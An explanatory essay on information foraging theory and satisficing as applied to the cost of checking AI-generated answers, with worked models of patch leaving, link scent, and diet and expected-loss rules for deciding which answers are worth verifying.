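# Information foraging theory and the cost of checking AI answers

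## What it takes to check an AI answer, and where the theory comes from

Information foraging theory describes how people look for information. It treats a person searching a library or the web much as ecologists treat an animal looking for food: every move takes time and effort, some places yield more than others, and people gradually adopt the habits that get them the most value for their effort. Satisficing, an older idea from economics, means stopping at the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Researchers developed both ideas decades before chatbots, with document collections and house sales in mind. Both bear on how people decide whether to check an AI system's answer and when to stop checking. Checking, or verification, is any act meant to find out whether the answer is true, such as opening a page it cites, searching the web or asking another system.

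Suppose someone asks Google when Bob Marley's home in Jamaica became a museum. An AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places on some of its results pages, appears above the usual results. It gives the year as 1987, with three links, but the right year is 1986. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the linked pages. One is a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella posted photos of a visit, with nothing about the opening date. Another is a travel blog with inexact information about the date, and the third is a Wikipedia page that contains both years. A report in Jamaica's Daily Gleaner from the day after the opening on May 11, 1986, settles the question, but it was not among the links.

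### The steps of a check

A person would have to suspect that answer before checking it, and nothing about a fluent sentence with a specific year in it looks doubtful. Google prints a line under each AI Overview warning that AI can make mistakes and advising people to double-check, but the line is the same under right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help people tell them apart. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the AI Overview, there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but directly beneath it was a Daily Mail headline about that death. Punwasi noticed the problem with almost no effort, whereas the person asking about the museum sees no such contradiction.

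The person then chooses a source, usually from its title, the site's name and a line or two of text. Choosing takes seconds, but a bad choice wastes the work that follows. Next, the person has to open the source, which can mean a wait, a paywall or a lost train of thought. *RefVerifier* (2026), an automated checker, uses language models to check the claims in scientific manuscripts against the works they cite. The median run took 634 seconds, and fetching the references typically took more than 65% of the running time, because of limits on outside databases and slow PDF downloads. People read far more slowly than language models, so these proportions will not apply to them, but they still have to fetch the sources.

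With the page open, the person must find the passage. For another question, about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview linked to the right website but got the answer wrong. Anyone checking it had to look through a list of 165 inductees. Then the person compares the passage with the claim. *HoT* (2025) gives a rough idea of how long this takes under easy conditions. In its experiment, 63 students judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with the question on the screen, highlights marking the supporting facts, and no need to look for a source. They took about 47 seconds per answer, nearly 25% less time than without the highlights.

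Sometimes sources contradict each other, or one contradicts itself, as the Wikipedia page on the museum does. The person then has to choose, open and read another source. This process has no set stopping point, so a quick check can turn into research.

Even checking that a cited work exists takes several steps. In the manual protocol in *CiteAudit* (2026), the checker searches scholarly databases, publishers' sites and repositories, then compares the reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifiers with the results before marking it as real. Checking whether the work supports the claim is a separate task.

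The cost of checking is the time, attention and interruption it takes, including what the person could have done instead. It bears little relation to the cost of producing the answer. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, fact-check misinformation articles written by language models. With the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to check. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the average cost of checking. These are machine prices for deliberately false articles, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary reader spends, but the gap is wide enough that it is hard to doubt that checking costs more than writing.

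The work of checking may also fall to someone other than the person who used the AI. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) looks at legal documents, where newer models include more citations per document and lesser-known cases are harder to verify. Attorneys already blame lack of time for not checking AI-generated citations in their own filings. When they skip the check, the work passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges, who are in a poor position to do it.

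### Building an answer and auditing one

People given a list of links have to build the answer themselves. They open a few pages, see where the pages agree, and form a view along the way, so they do a good deal of checking without deciding to. When they are given a finished answer, any checking comes afterwards. *AI Search Didn’t Remove Cognitive Load, It Moved It*, an August 2026 essay by the consultant Duane Forrester in Search Engine Journal, describes the new task as auditing an answer that already exists. The auditor has to ask whether a linked page supports the sentence, what the system left out, and how it settled conflicts among its sources. In the museum case, one of the linked pages showed the conflict, but the summary gave only a single year.

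Forrester argues from experience in the search industry and did not measure any of this. He also grants that some of the old effort is gone, which benefits anyone whose answer was right. But *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a study of how people seek information with ChatGPT, is consistent with his argument. People let the chatbot select information for them, and its interface gave them fewer chances to select it themselves.

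How hard an AI answer is to check depends on the kind of system that produced it. AI Overviews come from a version of Google's Gemini model that works with the company's ranking system. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) classes them as summaries of web content, unlike chatbot replies that rely on a model's training alone. Ordinary results appear on the same page, so users can scroll down a little to compare the answer with other sources. The cited sources may be harder to reach. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that a desktop browser highlights up to three of them, while a phone may show none until the user taps to see more. Repeating the search is a weak check because Google may generate a new answer each time, and one can be right and the next wrong.

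A chatbot that searches the web replies in a conversation, often with links but without a list of competing pages. To find a page the chatbot did not pick, the person has to look elsewhere. Checking an agent's work takes even longer, because an agent may search, read files, run calculations and write up the result, and an early mistake can affect every later step. Whoever receives the result has to decide whether to check only the conclusion or also the steps behind it.

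### Where the terms come from

Satisficing began as an objection to the economics of the 1950s, in which people knew their options and calculated the best one. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon proposed a more modest account of choice in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, using the example of someone selling a house. Offers arrive in sequence, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer above it, even though a better one might come later. That threshold is the aspiration level, the standard an option must meet for the search to stop. It rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they struggle to find them. Simon used the verb "satisfice" for this kind of choice in a companion paper in 1956.

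Other economists kept the calculation and added the cost of searching to it. In George Stigler's 1961 theory, a buyer keeps searching until the cost of one more search equals its expected return. Simon (1978) objected in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that the buyer would then have to estimate those costs and returns in a situation already too complex to work out. The objection applies well to AI answers, because a person looking at the museum summary does not know how likely it is to be wrong or how long it would take to find out, and can learn either only by doing much of the check.

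How far the person searches then depends largely on what they count as good enough. Someone who will accept any plausible year will stop at the summary without checking it, while someone who wants a year confirmed by a newspaper from the time will have to keep searching.

The foraging part of the theory comes from ecology. Food tends to lie in patches, such as a bush full of berries, and an animal finds less and less as it strips a patch. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov calculated that the animal should leave once its rate of intake falls to the average for the whole habitat, including travel time. It should therefore stay longer when patches are farther apart, and great tits did so in a 1977 experiment.

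In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (1995), Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card applied this to people using computers. They worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto with a program that sorted huge document collections into clusters, and they treated each cluster as a patch. On the web, a patch can be a web page, a page of search results or a chatbot's answer, and the travel cost is the effort of getting from one to the next. For the person with the museum question, the summary is one patch and the Gleaner's archive is another, which takes a lot of effort to reach.

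Pirolli and Card also borrowed the ecologists' diet model, which predicts which kinds of prey a predator will chase or ignore. Their example is junk mail. If reading it is a poor use of time, the decision to ignore it doesn't depend on how much arrives. *Information Farming* (2026), which reviews the theory, describes some information seekers as specialists who keep to a few high-value sources and others as generalists who use a wider range. Someone who always checks a drug dose but never checks film trivia has a diet in the same sense.

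The remaining term, information scent, refers to the cues a person uses to guess what a source contains before opening it. *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) deals with a screen on which four lines of text might have to represent 100,000 documents. *SNIF-ACT* (Fu and Pirolli, 2007) gives a simpler example, in which a person looking for medical treatments for cancer sees a link whose label includes the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". None of these words is in the person's goal, but words like "patient" and "medical" often occur together, so the link looks promising.

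Scent in this sense is about relevance, not truth. All three links under the museum answer were relevant, but none settled the date. Links can even do harm. Forrester's essay reports an experiment in which Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found that references raised people's trust in AI search results even when the references were wrong or invented.

*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) combined the patch, scent and diet models. The theory assumes that people, when possible, change their strategies or their surroundings to gain valuable information at the highest rate. Like Simon, who had rejected the idea of people as tireless calculators, Pirolli and Card had accepted in 1995 that people satisfice. They used the optimum to describe what a given environment rewards, without assuming that people compute it or always reach it.

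Some researchers now apply the theory's vocabulary directly to AI answers. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) studied blind people who looked for technical help in accessibility forums and from AI tools. They quit the forums when navigation became overwhelming and the AI tools when false answers made checking too much work. Foraging theory would predict this, though the study used the theory to interpret its findings, not to test it.

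### Clicking, checking and being right

Chapekis and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. This figure is a sound measure of visits to cited pages, but a poor measure of how many people check the answer. The researchers inferred what people did from the next page each person visited, and counted a click on a source if that page matched one of the first three links in the Overview. They counted people who doubted the answer as continuing to search Google if they typed a new query, and as leaving Google if they went straight to a trusted website. They also counted a click when someone opened a cited page out of curiosity, without doubting the answer.

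To count checks, a researcher needs to know what people were trying to do, but asking them can mislead. *Learning by Chatting?* separates expressing an intent to verify from consulting another source. In three instances, people mentioned an intent to verify but then described no check.

A real check doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Someone could read all three links about the museum carefully and still not know the year. In the *HoT* experiment, the whole task was to judge the answers, so everyone was checking. With highlights, participants accepted about 45% of the AI's wrong answers, which is overreliance, and rejected about 16% of its right ones, which is underreliance. The highlights saved time, but they also tended to make people believe an answer was accurate.

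People can be right without checking. The startup Oumi tested AI Overviews on 4,326 searches in February 2026 and found 91% of the answers accurate. Google disputes the analysis, partly because the test questions contained errors. If the figure is roughly correct, a person who accepted every answer would have been right about nine times in ten. A study that reports only how often people end up right can therefore make careless users look good. To find out whether checking helps, researchers have to look separately at what people did with the wrong answers and at the right answers they rejected.

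## When a reader stops looking: the patch, scent and satisficing models

Under Charnov's rule, which ecologists call the marginal value theorem, a forager should leave a patch once its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole environment, counting travel time. The patch may still hold plenty of food when the forager leaves.

The rule also applies to a person reading pages. Suppose that after t minutes on a page, a reader has a share g(t) = t/(t + a) of its useful information. The reader has half of it at t = a and two-thirds at t = 2a, but never quite all of it. If getting to the next page takes T minutes, the reader gains g(t) every t + T minutes, and wants the t that maximizes g(t)/(t + T).

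At the best t, the rate of gain on the page equals the overall average. The rate of gain at time t is the derivative of g, which is a/(t + a)², so the condition is

a/(t + a)² = t/[(t + a)(t + T)].

Multiplying out gives t² = aT, so the best stay is the square root of aT.

If a = 4 minutes and the next page is also 4 minutes away, perhaps on another floor of a library, the best stay is 4 minutes. The reader leaves with half of what the page holds and averages 0.0625 of a page's worth per minute. If the travel time drops to 15 seconds, the best stay falls to 1 minute. The reader leaves with only a fifth of what the page holds, but the average rises to 0.16 per minute because new pages come so quickly. Someone who still stayed 4 minutes would average about 0.12 and lose roughly a quarter of the possible gain. In this model, shallow reading is the right response to short travel times, even though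 neither the pages nor the reader has changed.

### How far to trust the theorem

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, which Stephens (1990) sets out in *Foraging Theory*. The forager knows how rich the patches are and how often it will meet them, recognizes each type on sight, and eventually gets less and less from a patch. In animals, the theorem predicts well whether a stay will get longer or shorter, but predicts its exact length poorly. Researchers have found that longer travel goes with longer stays in nearly every case they have studied. But when Stephens and John Krebs tabulated 125 studies of foraging models, they counted only 11 clear quantitative fits, although about 64% of the studies were not designed to test exact predictions.

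In *Patch leaving in humans* (Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd, 2008), 100 people played a computer fishing game for 45 minutes, earning 0.20 euros a fish. Fish surfaced at random, and less often as a pond emptied. Moving to a new pond took 15 or 25 seconds. Ninety-six of the players stayed at ponds longer, on average, than would have maximized their catch. Where the ponds held nearly equal numbers of fish, the average stay was 168 seconds and the best was 100. Depending on the version of the game, players caught fish at 72% to 86% of the best possible rate.

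They seemed to decide when to leave partly by how long they had waited for a fish. They waited too long, but a rule based on waiting time would have earned them 88% to 97% of the maximum if the time had been set correctly. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes similar rules for simulating people who read search results, such as leaving after a set time or a set time after the last useful find. People can follow these rules without knowing the average for the whole environment.

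### How a link gets its scent

The theorem covers when to leave a patch but not which one to try next. Foraging theory uses scent to explain that choice. Fu and Pirolli's SNIF-ACT, a computer simulation of a person browsing the web, calculates the scent of each link. It represents the person's knowledge of language as a network of words, some more strongly associated than others. When the simulated person reads a link, activation spreads from the words in the link to the words in the goal, for example from "patient" to "medical". The link's scent is the total activation that reaches the goal.

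For each word i in the goal, the activation is

A(i) = B(i) + the sum, over every word j in the link, of W(j) × S(j,i).

S(j,i) is the strength of the association between link word j and goal word i, and W(j) is the attention the person gives to the link word. B(i) reflects how common the goal word is overall. Fu and Pirolli set it to zero because the goal stayed the same throughout each task. The scent is the sum of A(i) over all the words in the goal.

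The strengths come from word counts. Two words have a strong association if they appear near each other more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Fu and Pirolli took the counts from large collections of documents and, for rare words, from the web, so they didn't have to estimate the strengths from the behavior they were trying to predict. Attention to each word falls as a link gets longer, and adding text beyond about 20 words hardly changes the total.

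In SNIF-ACT 1.0, the simulated user looks at every link on the page and then picks one, with a probability proportional to e^(scent/t), where t is a noise setting that was set to 1. If two links have scents of 10 and 8, the user picks the stronger one about 88% of the time. A link's chance of being picked therefore depends on the scents of the other links on the page as well as its own.

If scent is strong enough that people choose the right link every time, the number of pages they visit grows in proportion to the distance to the page they want. If weak scent leads them to follow some wrong links at each step as well, the number grows exponentially. Someone who has to try two links on every page could visit 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 pages to find something three steps away. This matters when checking an AI answer means going to a travel blog and then to whatever the blog's writer relied on.

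A link containing "Bob Marley", "museum" and "Jamaica" gets the same score whether the page behind it gives 1986 or 1987. The calculation also adds extra weight to words that appear in both the link and the goal. An AI answer usually repeats the words of the question, so by this measure it would have a very strong scent even when wrong.

### Click, read on or go back

In SNIF-ACT 1.0, the simulated user reads every link on a page before choosing, which few people do. Fu and Pirolli replaced this with satisficing in version 2.0. The simulated user reads the links in order and, after each one, can read the next link, click on the best link so far, or go back to the previous page. Each option has a value, and the values determine the probability of choosing each option, as before.

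The rule for updating these values is Bayesian, which means that the user starts with an expectation and revises it as evidence comes in. The expectation here is the chance of finding the target, and it starts out as if the user remembered a certain number of earlier successes. Each link that the user reads without reaching the target counts as a failure, but a link with a strong scent makes the target seem closer. The resulting formulas are short:

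- Reading on: (old value + scent of the latest link) / (1 + number of links read)
- Clicking: (old value + scent of the best link so far) / (1 + k + number of links read), with k set to 5
- Going back: average scent of previous pages − average scent of the links read on this page − 5, the cost of going back

Fu and Pirolli give the example of a made-up page on which the first five links have scents of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and all later links have 2. The previous pages averaged 10. At first the user will probably read on. After four links, the user is more likely to click on the first link than to read a fifth. If the user keeps reading anyway, the page looks increasingly worse than earlier ones. The value of going back rises from −5 after the first link to 0.5 after the eighth, and by then going back is the most likely choice.

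The simulated user's standard for what is good enough depends on the links and pages that came before, whereas Simon's house seller had a fixed price in mind. A user who has just seen a run of excellent pages will leave a mediocre one sooner than a user who has seen only bad ones. This is close to Charnov's rule, except that the user relies on a memory of recent pages instead of the average for the whole environment.

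### The two tests

Four people from Xerox's research center (PARC) and Stanford took part in the test of version 1.0. Each did two tasks, thinking aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The "eight subjects" in the paper's abstract are eight sets of data, two from each person. In one task they looked for four posters from the film *Antz*, and in the other for the date of a comedy troupe's visit to a university. They clicked on 91 links, choosing the link with the strongest calculated scent 19 times, the next strongest 15 times, and the link at the top of the page only twice.

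The evidence for the prediction about leaving was weaker. The average scent of the pages fell just before people left a site, as the theory predicts, but there were so few departures that the drop could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.56).

The test of version 2.0 used 74 people, about 30 on Yahoo's help pages and 44 on PARC's internal website. Across the two sites there were 16 tasks, such as finding out how to stop spam or where to download an expense report, and people were told not to use the sites' search boxes. Fu and Pirolli then compared how often people and each model chose each link. The table gives the share of the variation in people's choices that each model accounted for (R²).

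| Model | Yahoo help pages | PARC website |
|---|---|---|
| SNIF-ACT 2.0 (scent and satisficing) | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| SNIF-ACT 1.0 (scent only) | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Position on the page | 0.45 | 0.03 |

Version 2.0 accounted for 80% of the variation in how many times people went back from a page at Yahoo, and 73% at PARC.

The best evidence for satisficing is in the mistakes of version 1.0. It often chose links with a strong scent far down the page, which people never clicked. At PARC it missed 16 links that people often chose, 13 of which they would have come to early. In four PARC tasks, nobody found the right page, and version 2.0, which also stops at a good-enough link, never found it in 500 simulated attempts. Version 1.0, which reads thoroughly, found it between 7% and 24% of the time.

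These fits look a little better than they are. Fu and Pirolli put the simulated user back on the real users' path after every wrong choice, left out the pages that hardly anyone visited, and adjusted k to suit the data. When they let version 2.0 browse freely, it did worse than people on all nine easier tasks. The participants also had clear goals and only had to find a page, not judge whether it was accurate. SNIF-ACT is therefore good evidence about how people choose links, but it can only suggest what to look for in how they check answers.

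Hutchinson and colleagues also criticized Pirolli's 2005 model of when people start a new search for being unconnected with the patch models of behavioral ecology. The rule for going back in SNIF-ACT 2.0 is closer to those models, but it still compares scents, which are guesses about what lies ahead, rather than the amounts people have gained.

### An AI answer as a patch

In foraging terms, an AI answer is a rich patch that takes almost no effort to reach, but it is short, so readers use it up quickly. Suppose a reader gets half its value in 10 seconds and needs another 10 seconds to type the next question. By the square-root rule, the best stay is 10 seconds. After that the reader should move on, but the theorem gives no reason to choose a source that could confirm the answer over the next question or email, which is usually quicker to reach.

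The theorem also fits checking poorly because the gains from a check don't shrink steadily, as they do when reading a page. Someone who opens the Wikipedia article on the museum and closes it before finding the date has gained nothing. Most of the value comes at the end, when the reader finds the passage and compares it with the answer. Hutchinson and colleagues note that the theorem is only approximate when a patch holds few items, and a page opened for a check may hold just one.

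Checks fit better with a rule that SNIF-ACT 1.0 takes from the study of animal foraging. Under this rule, a forager that spends time on one activity gives up what it could have gained elsewhere, which is the average rate of gain multiplied by the time spent. A check is worth starting only if its expected benefit is larger than that.

In the worked example, a reader who spends three minutes on a check gives up 3 × 0.0625, or about 0.19, of a page's worth of information when pages are 4 minutes apart, and 0.48 when they are 15 seconds apart. The check takes just as long and is just as likely to catch a mistake, but it now has to be worth more than twice as much. An AI system that produces answers faster therefore makes readers give up more information for each check, even if it does nothing to the sources.

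The patch model holds only if the reader has other valuable things to do. Someone with one question and a free afternoon gives up very little by checking. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same answers and sources, but only one group a queue of further tasks. If both groups checked the same amount, that would count against the model.

People may be even less inclined to check than this suggests. Stephens reviews evidence that animals prefer less food soon to more food later, in ways the standard models don't predict. If people treat information similarly, they would tend to move on rather than check, because the next answer arrives in seconds, while the benefit of catching an error may come weeks later or never.

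### Errors that never come to light

According to Stephens, ecologists have proposed two reasons for leaving a patch. Charnov's is that the patch is running out. In 1977, Oaten added that a forager may learn from experience that the patch was poor to begin with. A bird that has found few insects has some evidence that the tree is a bad one, and the players in the fishing game could see every fish they caught. But someone who reads that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, which is the wrong year, seems to have found exactly what they were looking for and is as satisfied as if the year were right.

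Oaten's reason for leaving therefore doesn't work for readers who don't check. They remember a wrong answer as a success, so it raises their expectations of the system just as a right answer would. Those expectations give them a reason not to check the next answer, so they get no better evidence next time either. This is a deduction from the models, not an experimental result, but it assumes only that people judge a source by their past experience with it.

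Occasional checks help less than one might expect. Suppose that 9% of answers are wrong, roughly the figure from Oumi's test of AI Overviews. Someone who checks five answers at random has a 62% chance of finding no errors. They would have to check 32 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This assumes that every check gives the right result, but checking the museum answer against the three links under it would not have done so.

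People are more likely to check an answer that looks odd, and they probably find more errors this way than they would by checking at random. But they learn mostly about odd-looking answers and miss the errors that look normal. Someone who has caught several strange errors may wrongly come to believe they can always spot one.

Even good feedback doesn't guarantee better performance. Players in the fishing game could see their results immediately and were paid for every fish. In the last half hour they seemed to be learning to leave earlier, but their catch rate did not improve overall.

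The argument is weaker where errors are easy to notice. Faulty code may fail to run, and someone given the wrong opening hours may arrive to find the door locked. In the Hulk Hogan example, the headline was right under the answer. People also hear about others' bad experiences. Their opinion of an AI system should therefore be most accurate for tasks where mistakes have quick and visible consequences, and least accurate for facts that hardly anyone will act on, like the museum's opening year. Researchers could test this by telling some users, a week later, which of their answers had been wrong, and seeing whether they then checked similar answers more often.

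### The chat as one long patch

All this assumes that the theory applies to chatbots. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) examine whether it does in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, by comparing two imaginary people who want to learn about mutual funds. Webby searches Google, opens promising pages and leaves the disappointing ones. Chad asks ChatGPT, rewords his question, asks for simpler terms and occasionally, when something looks suspicious, asks for evidence or checks elsewhere. The comparison leads to five sets of hypotheses, which the researchers describe as preliminary and unverified.

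Some of the hypotheses concern only costs. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that explaining what one wants takes more effort with a chatbot than with a search engine, though they also observe that chatbots often give reasonable answers to vague requests. They also expect gathering information scattered over several replies to take more effort. People can usually find a web page again, but the same prompt may produce a different answer, so they end up scrolling through the chat history. If these hypotheses are right, researchers have to change the cost values in the theory but not the theory itself.

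Treating a chat as a single patch is a more serious problem. Unlike a web page, a chat has no clear edges, because it grows and changes as the person asks more questions. Charnov's theorem assumes that a patch runs down. If every new prompt refills it, the rate of gain may never fall to the average, and the theorem no longer predicts when the person will leave. The fishing game adds another concern, because people who tend to stay too long in a patch would ask the chatbot another question when they should be checking an outside source.

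But the problem may come from how one defines a patch. If each reply is a patch and each prompt a short trip, the theorem applies as before, with a very small travel time T. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour leave open which definition is closer to how users see a chat. Slowing the chatbot down would be one way to find out. If people spent longer on each reply when the next one took 30 seconds to arrive, they would be treating replies as patches, and the theorem would still apply.

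Another hypothesis is that chatbot users don't see the alternatives. Webby can see the other search results, whereas Chad gets one answer and has little idea what else exists. This matters because the decision to leave a patch depends on how it compares with the others.

The fully informed forager is an idealization, though. Web users don't know the average value of the web either, so SNIF-ACT 2.0 uses a memory of recent pages instead. Regular chatbot users may remember mostly chatbot answers, which leaves them nothing different to compare the next one with. Users who see an AI Overview can still compare it with the ordinary results.

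The hypothesis about trust would change the theory most. People can judge a link's scent before opening it, but they have nothing comparable to judge before asking a chatbot a question. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour therefore propose that they rely on trust, a general expectation built from experience, reputation and hearsay. Once the reply arrives, people assess its relevance and accuracy, and their trust affects how much effort they put into assessing its accuracy.

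SNIF-ACT has no term for accuracy, so someone would have to add one. A simple way would be to multiply an answer's relevance by the chance that it is true. Readers can judge relevance by reading the answer, but to judge its truth they often have only their trust in the system, which doesn't fall when errors go unnoticed. Scent also differs from link to link, whereas this trust applies to everything the chatbot produces. It may affect how much a person checks overall, but it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

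The theory has failed outright before. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour cite a 2013 study by Markel Vigo and Simon Harper, who found that scent did not always guide people using screen readers, the software that reads web pages aloud to blind users. When an interface makes cues hard to reach, people may not weigh costs and benefits as the theory expects. By contrast, explaining the behavior of the blind users in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* takes only new parameters. AI tools at first offered them a stronger scent for less effort than the forums did, and they routinely switched between the two.

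### Farming instead of foraging

Leif Azzopardi and Adam Roegiest think the foraging metaphor is becoming less useful. In *Information Farming*, they compare generative AI to the Neolithic Revolution, when people who had gathered their food began to grow it. In their comparison, a prompt is a seed, follow-up questions make the answer grow, asking for a shorter answer is pruning, and removing errors is weeding. A good prompt can be reused, like seed saved for the next season.

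Azzopardi and Roegiest give the example of a researcher writing about the laws of information retrieval. A forager runs many searches, follows citations, reads the papers and summarizes them. A farmer asks an AI system for a list of the laws, then for definitions and examples, and finally for a table. They expect farming to displace much of the foraging people do now. They support this with historical parallels and other people's studies of AI users, not an experiment of their own.

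The proposal keeps much of foraging theory. *Information Farming* accepts that farmers, like foragers, try to get the most information for their effort, that returns still diminish, and that farming and foraging complement each other. Foraging theory also already includes ways people improve their surroundings, known as enrichment. The usual examples are searching and filtering, which make a patch richer before the person starts to read. Writing a better prompt is also enrichment. In the worked example, the farmer puts effort into shortening T or steepening g(t), both of which the forager takes as given.

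Charnov's theorem doesn't account for one part of the proposal, that effort spent on a prompt now can also help with later work. A farmer writing a second article can reuse the old prompt, while a forager starts almost from scratch. The theorem would need an extension in which people accept a lower rate of gain now in return for a higher one later.

Weeding is the weak point for checking. *Information Farming* recognizes that weeding probably takes much more effort than pruning, because the farmer has to find the weeds. Its sample weeding prompt tells the AI system that its mathematics for Bradford's law, a rule about how articles are spread across journals, is wrong, and supplies the correct formula. A farmer who doesn't already know the formula would have to forage for it before writing that prompt.

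Reusing a prompt saves the time spent writing it, but not the time spent checking its output. The output of an AI system can vary even when the prompt doesn't, so each new output may contain new errors. Suppose a prompt takes 20 minutes to write and its output takes 10 minutes to check. The first time, checking is a third of the work. When the user runs the prompt again, checking is nearly all of the work, so skipping it looks like an enormous gain in productivity.

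One easy check is to put the same query to several AI systems. *Information Farming* recommends rotating between systems, and cites a comparison in which six of them gave broadly similar information in response to the same queries, although their outputs varied wildly. If one system gives 1986 for the museum and another gives 1987, the reader learns that at least one of them is wrong, which a single answer would not have shown. Agreement is harder to interpret, since two systems may have taken the same wrong year from the same page.

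## Which answers are worth checking: the diet model and expected-loss models

Someone who asks an AI system thirty questions in a day won't have time to check every answer properly. The diet model deals with a predator's version of this problem. It ranks each kind of prey by profitability, which is its value divided by the time it takes to handle once found. The predator should always take the most profitable kind. It should take a less profitable kind only if that yields more value for the time spent than moving on to look for something better.

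With two kinds of prey, the condition is short. If the better kind has a value of e1, takes h1 minutes to handle and takes f1 minutes to find, the forager should take the other kind only if

e2/h2 > e1/(h1 + f1).

Suppose a researcher takes 20 minutes to find a good paper and 40 minutes to read it, and learns 30 useful facts, or 0.5 facts a minute. A blog post with 2 useful facts takes 5 minutes to read, or 0.4 facts a minute, so the researcher should skip it. If good papers took 50 minutes to find, they would yield only 0.33 facts a minute, and blog posts would be worth reading. The number of blog posts doesn't affect the decision, which is the reasoning behind Pirolli and Card's junk-mail example.

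The model also predicts that a forager will always take a given kind of item or never take it, which ecologists call the zero-one rule. According to Stephens, studies have consistently rejected this rule, although animals preferred the more profitable prey in over 75% of the relevant studies in one tabulation. Stephens had already found that the rule disappears as soon as the forager's choices vary even a little. It would therefore be surprising if people checked all answers of one kind and none of another, but they may still favor the most worthwhile checks.

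Two items are the same type if the forager can't tell them apart. Stephens points out that two species are one type of prey if one mimics the other. Similarly, the right and wrong dates for Bob Marley's museum are one type to someone who doesn't know the answer, so that person's rule for checking has to treat them alike.

### A rule for AI answers

To apply the diet model to AI answers, treat each possible check as an item of prey. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and d the chance that a check catches and fixes an error. Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. With a check, it falls to (1 − d)·p·L, so the check is worth d·p·L. If the check takes h minutes and the person could otherwise gain w a minute, the check pays when d·p·L/h > w. This is the same as

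d·p·L > c,

where c = w·h is the cost of the check. The rule leaves out one kind of harm, which is that a person who consults a bad source may end up rejecting a right answer.

The table applies the rule to three questions, with invented numbers.

| Question | Chance of error (p) | Loss (L) | Chance of catching it (d) | Time | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 2% | $500 | 0.9 | 5 min | $1.80 |
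| Tax allowance | 5% | $100 | 0.8 | 8 min | $0.50 |
| Film trivia | 10% | $0.50 | 0.9 | 1 min | $0.045 |

If the person's time is worth $20 an hour, or 33 cents a minute, the dose and the tax allowance are worth checking. The film answer is not, although it is the most likely to be wrong and the quickest to check. If the person has other work worth $60 an hour, only the dose is worth checking.

### How a better system can leave more errors

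Suppose a wrong answer would cost the user $20 and a two-minute check catches 80% of errors. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the check costs $0.67. It is worth doing only if p, the probability that the answer is wrong, is above 0.67/(0.8 × 20), or about 4.2%.

If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the user should check every answer. The checks catch four-fifths of the errors, so 1% of the final answers are wrong. If a better system is wrong only 3% of the time, checking is no longer worth the effort. The user stops checking, and 3% of the final answers are wrong, three times as many as with the less accurate system.

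The user is still better off. Over 100 answers, checking the 5% system costs $67 and the one remaining error costs $20, for a total of $87. With the 3% system, the user doesn't check and loses $60 to three errors. The two additional errors cost $40, but skipping the checks saves more than three hours, worth $67. Checking the 3% system would have cost $79 in total, so the user was right to stop checking.

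But this accounting assumes that the user bears the whole loss. Suppose each error also costs other people $80. Over 100 answers, switching to the 3% system saves the user $27 but costs the others $160. The more accurate system increases total losses whenever an error costs other people more than about $13. With the $80 included, checking would pay at any error rate above about 0.8%. Attorneys who leave AI-generated citations for opposing counsel and judges to check similarly shift part of the burden of errors onto other people.

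Sometimes the company that sells the answers is supposed to check them. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from AI developers and resell them to customers who can't see how carefully the firm checks. In the model, firms that don't care about future business do no checking, while firms that do care check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose from an error. Answers in law and medicine should therefore be more reliable and more expensive. Iyidogan and Ozkes derive these results on the assumption that customers notice every false answer and then leave for good, but a firm that sold the wrong date for the museum would probably keep its customers.

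### Choosing how long to check

Errors tripled in the $20 example partly because the user had to check for the full two minutes or not at all. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who can choose how long to check an AI draft. The model is based partly on the theory of searching for lost objects. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find it.

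Each minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error than the one before, and the worker should stop when the next minute is no longer worth its cost. This happens when the chance that an unfound error remains has fallen to

κ/(loss from an error that gets through − cost of repairing one that the worker finds),

with everything measured in minutes. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this formula. A worker with a poor AI system checks for longer than a worker with a good one, but both stop at the same level of remaining risk. As long as the AI is wrong often enough to be worth checking, a better system saves time without making the finished work more accurate.

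In Lijo's main example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, and a missed error loses 600 minutes. The worker should stop checking when the chance that the draft still contains an error is about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to less than one, but 0.85% of the finished drafts are still wrong.

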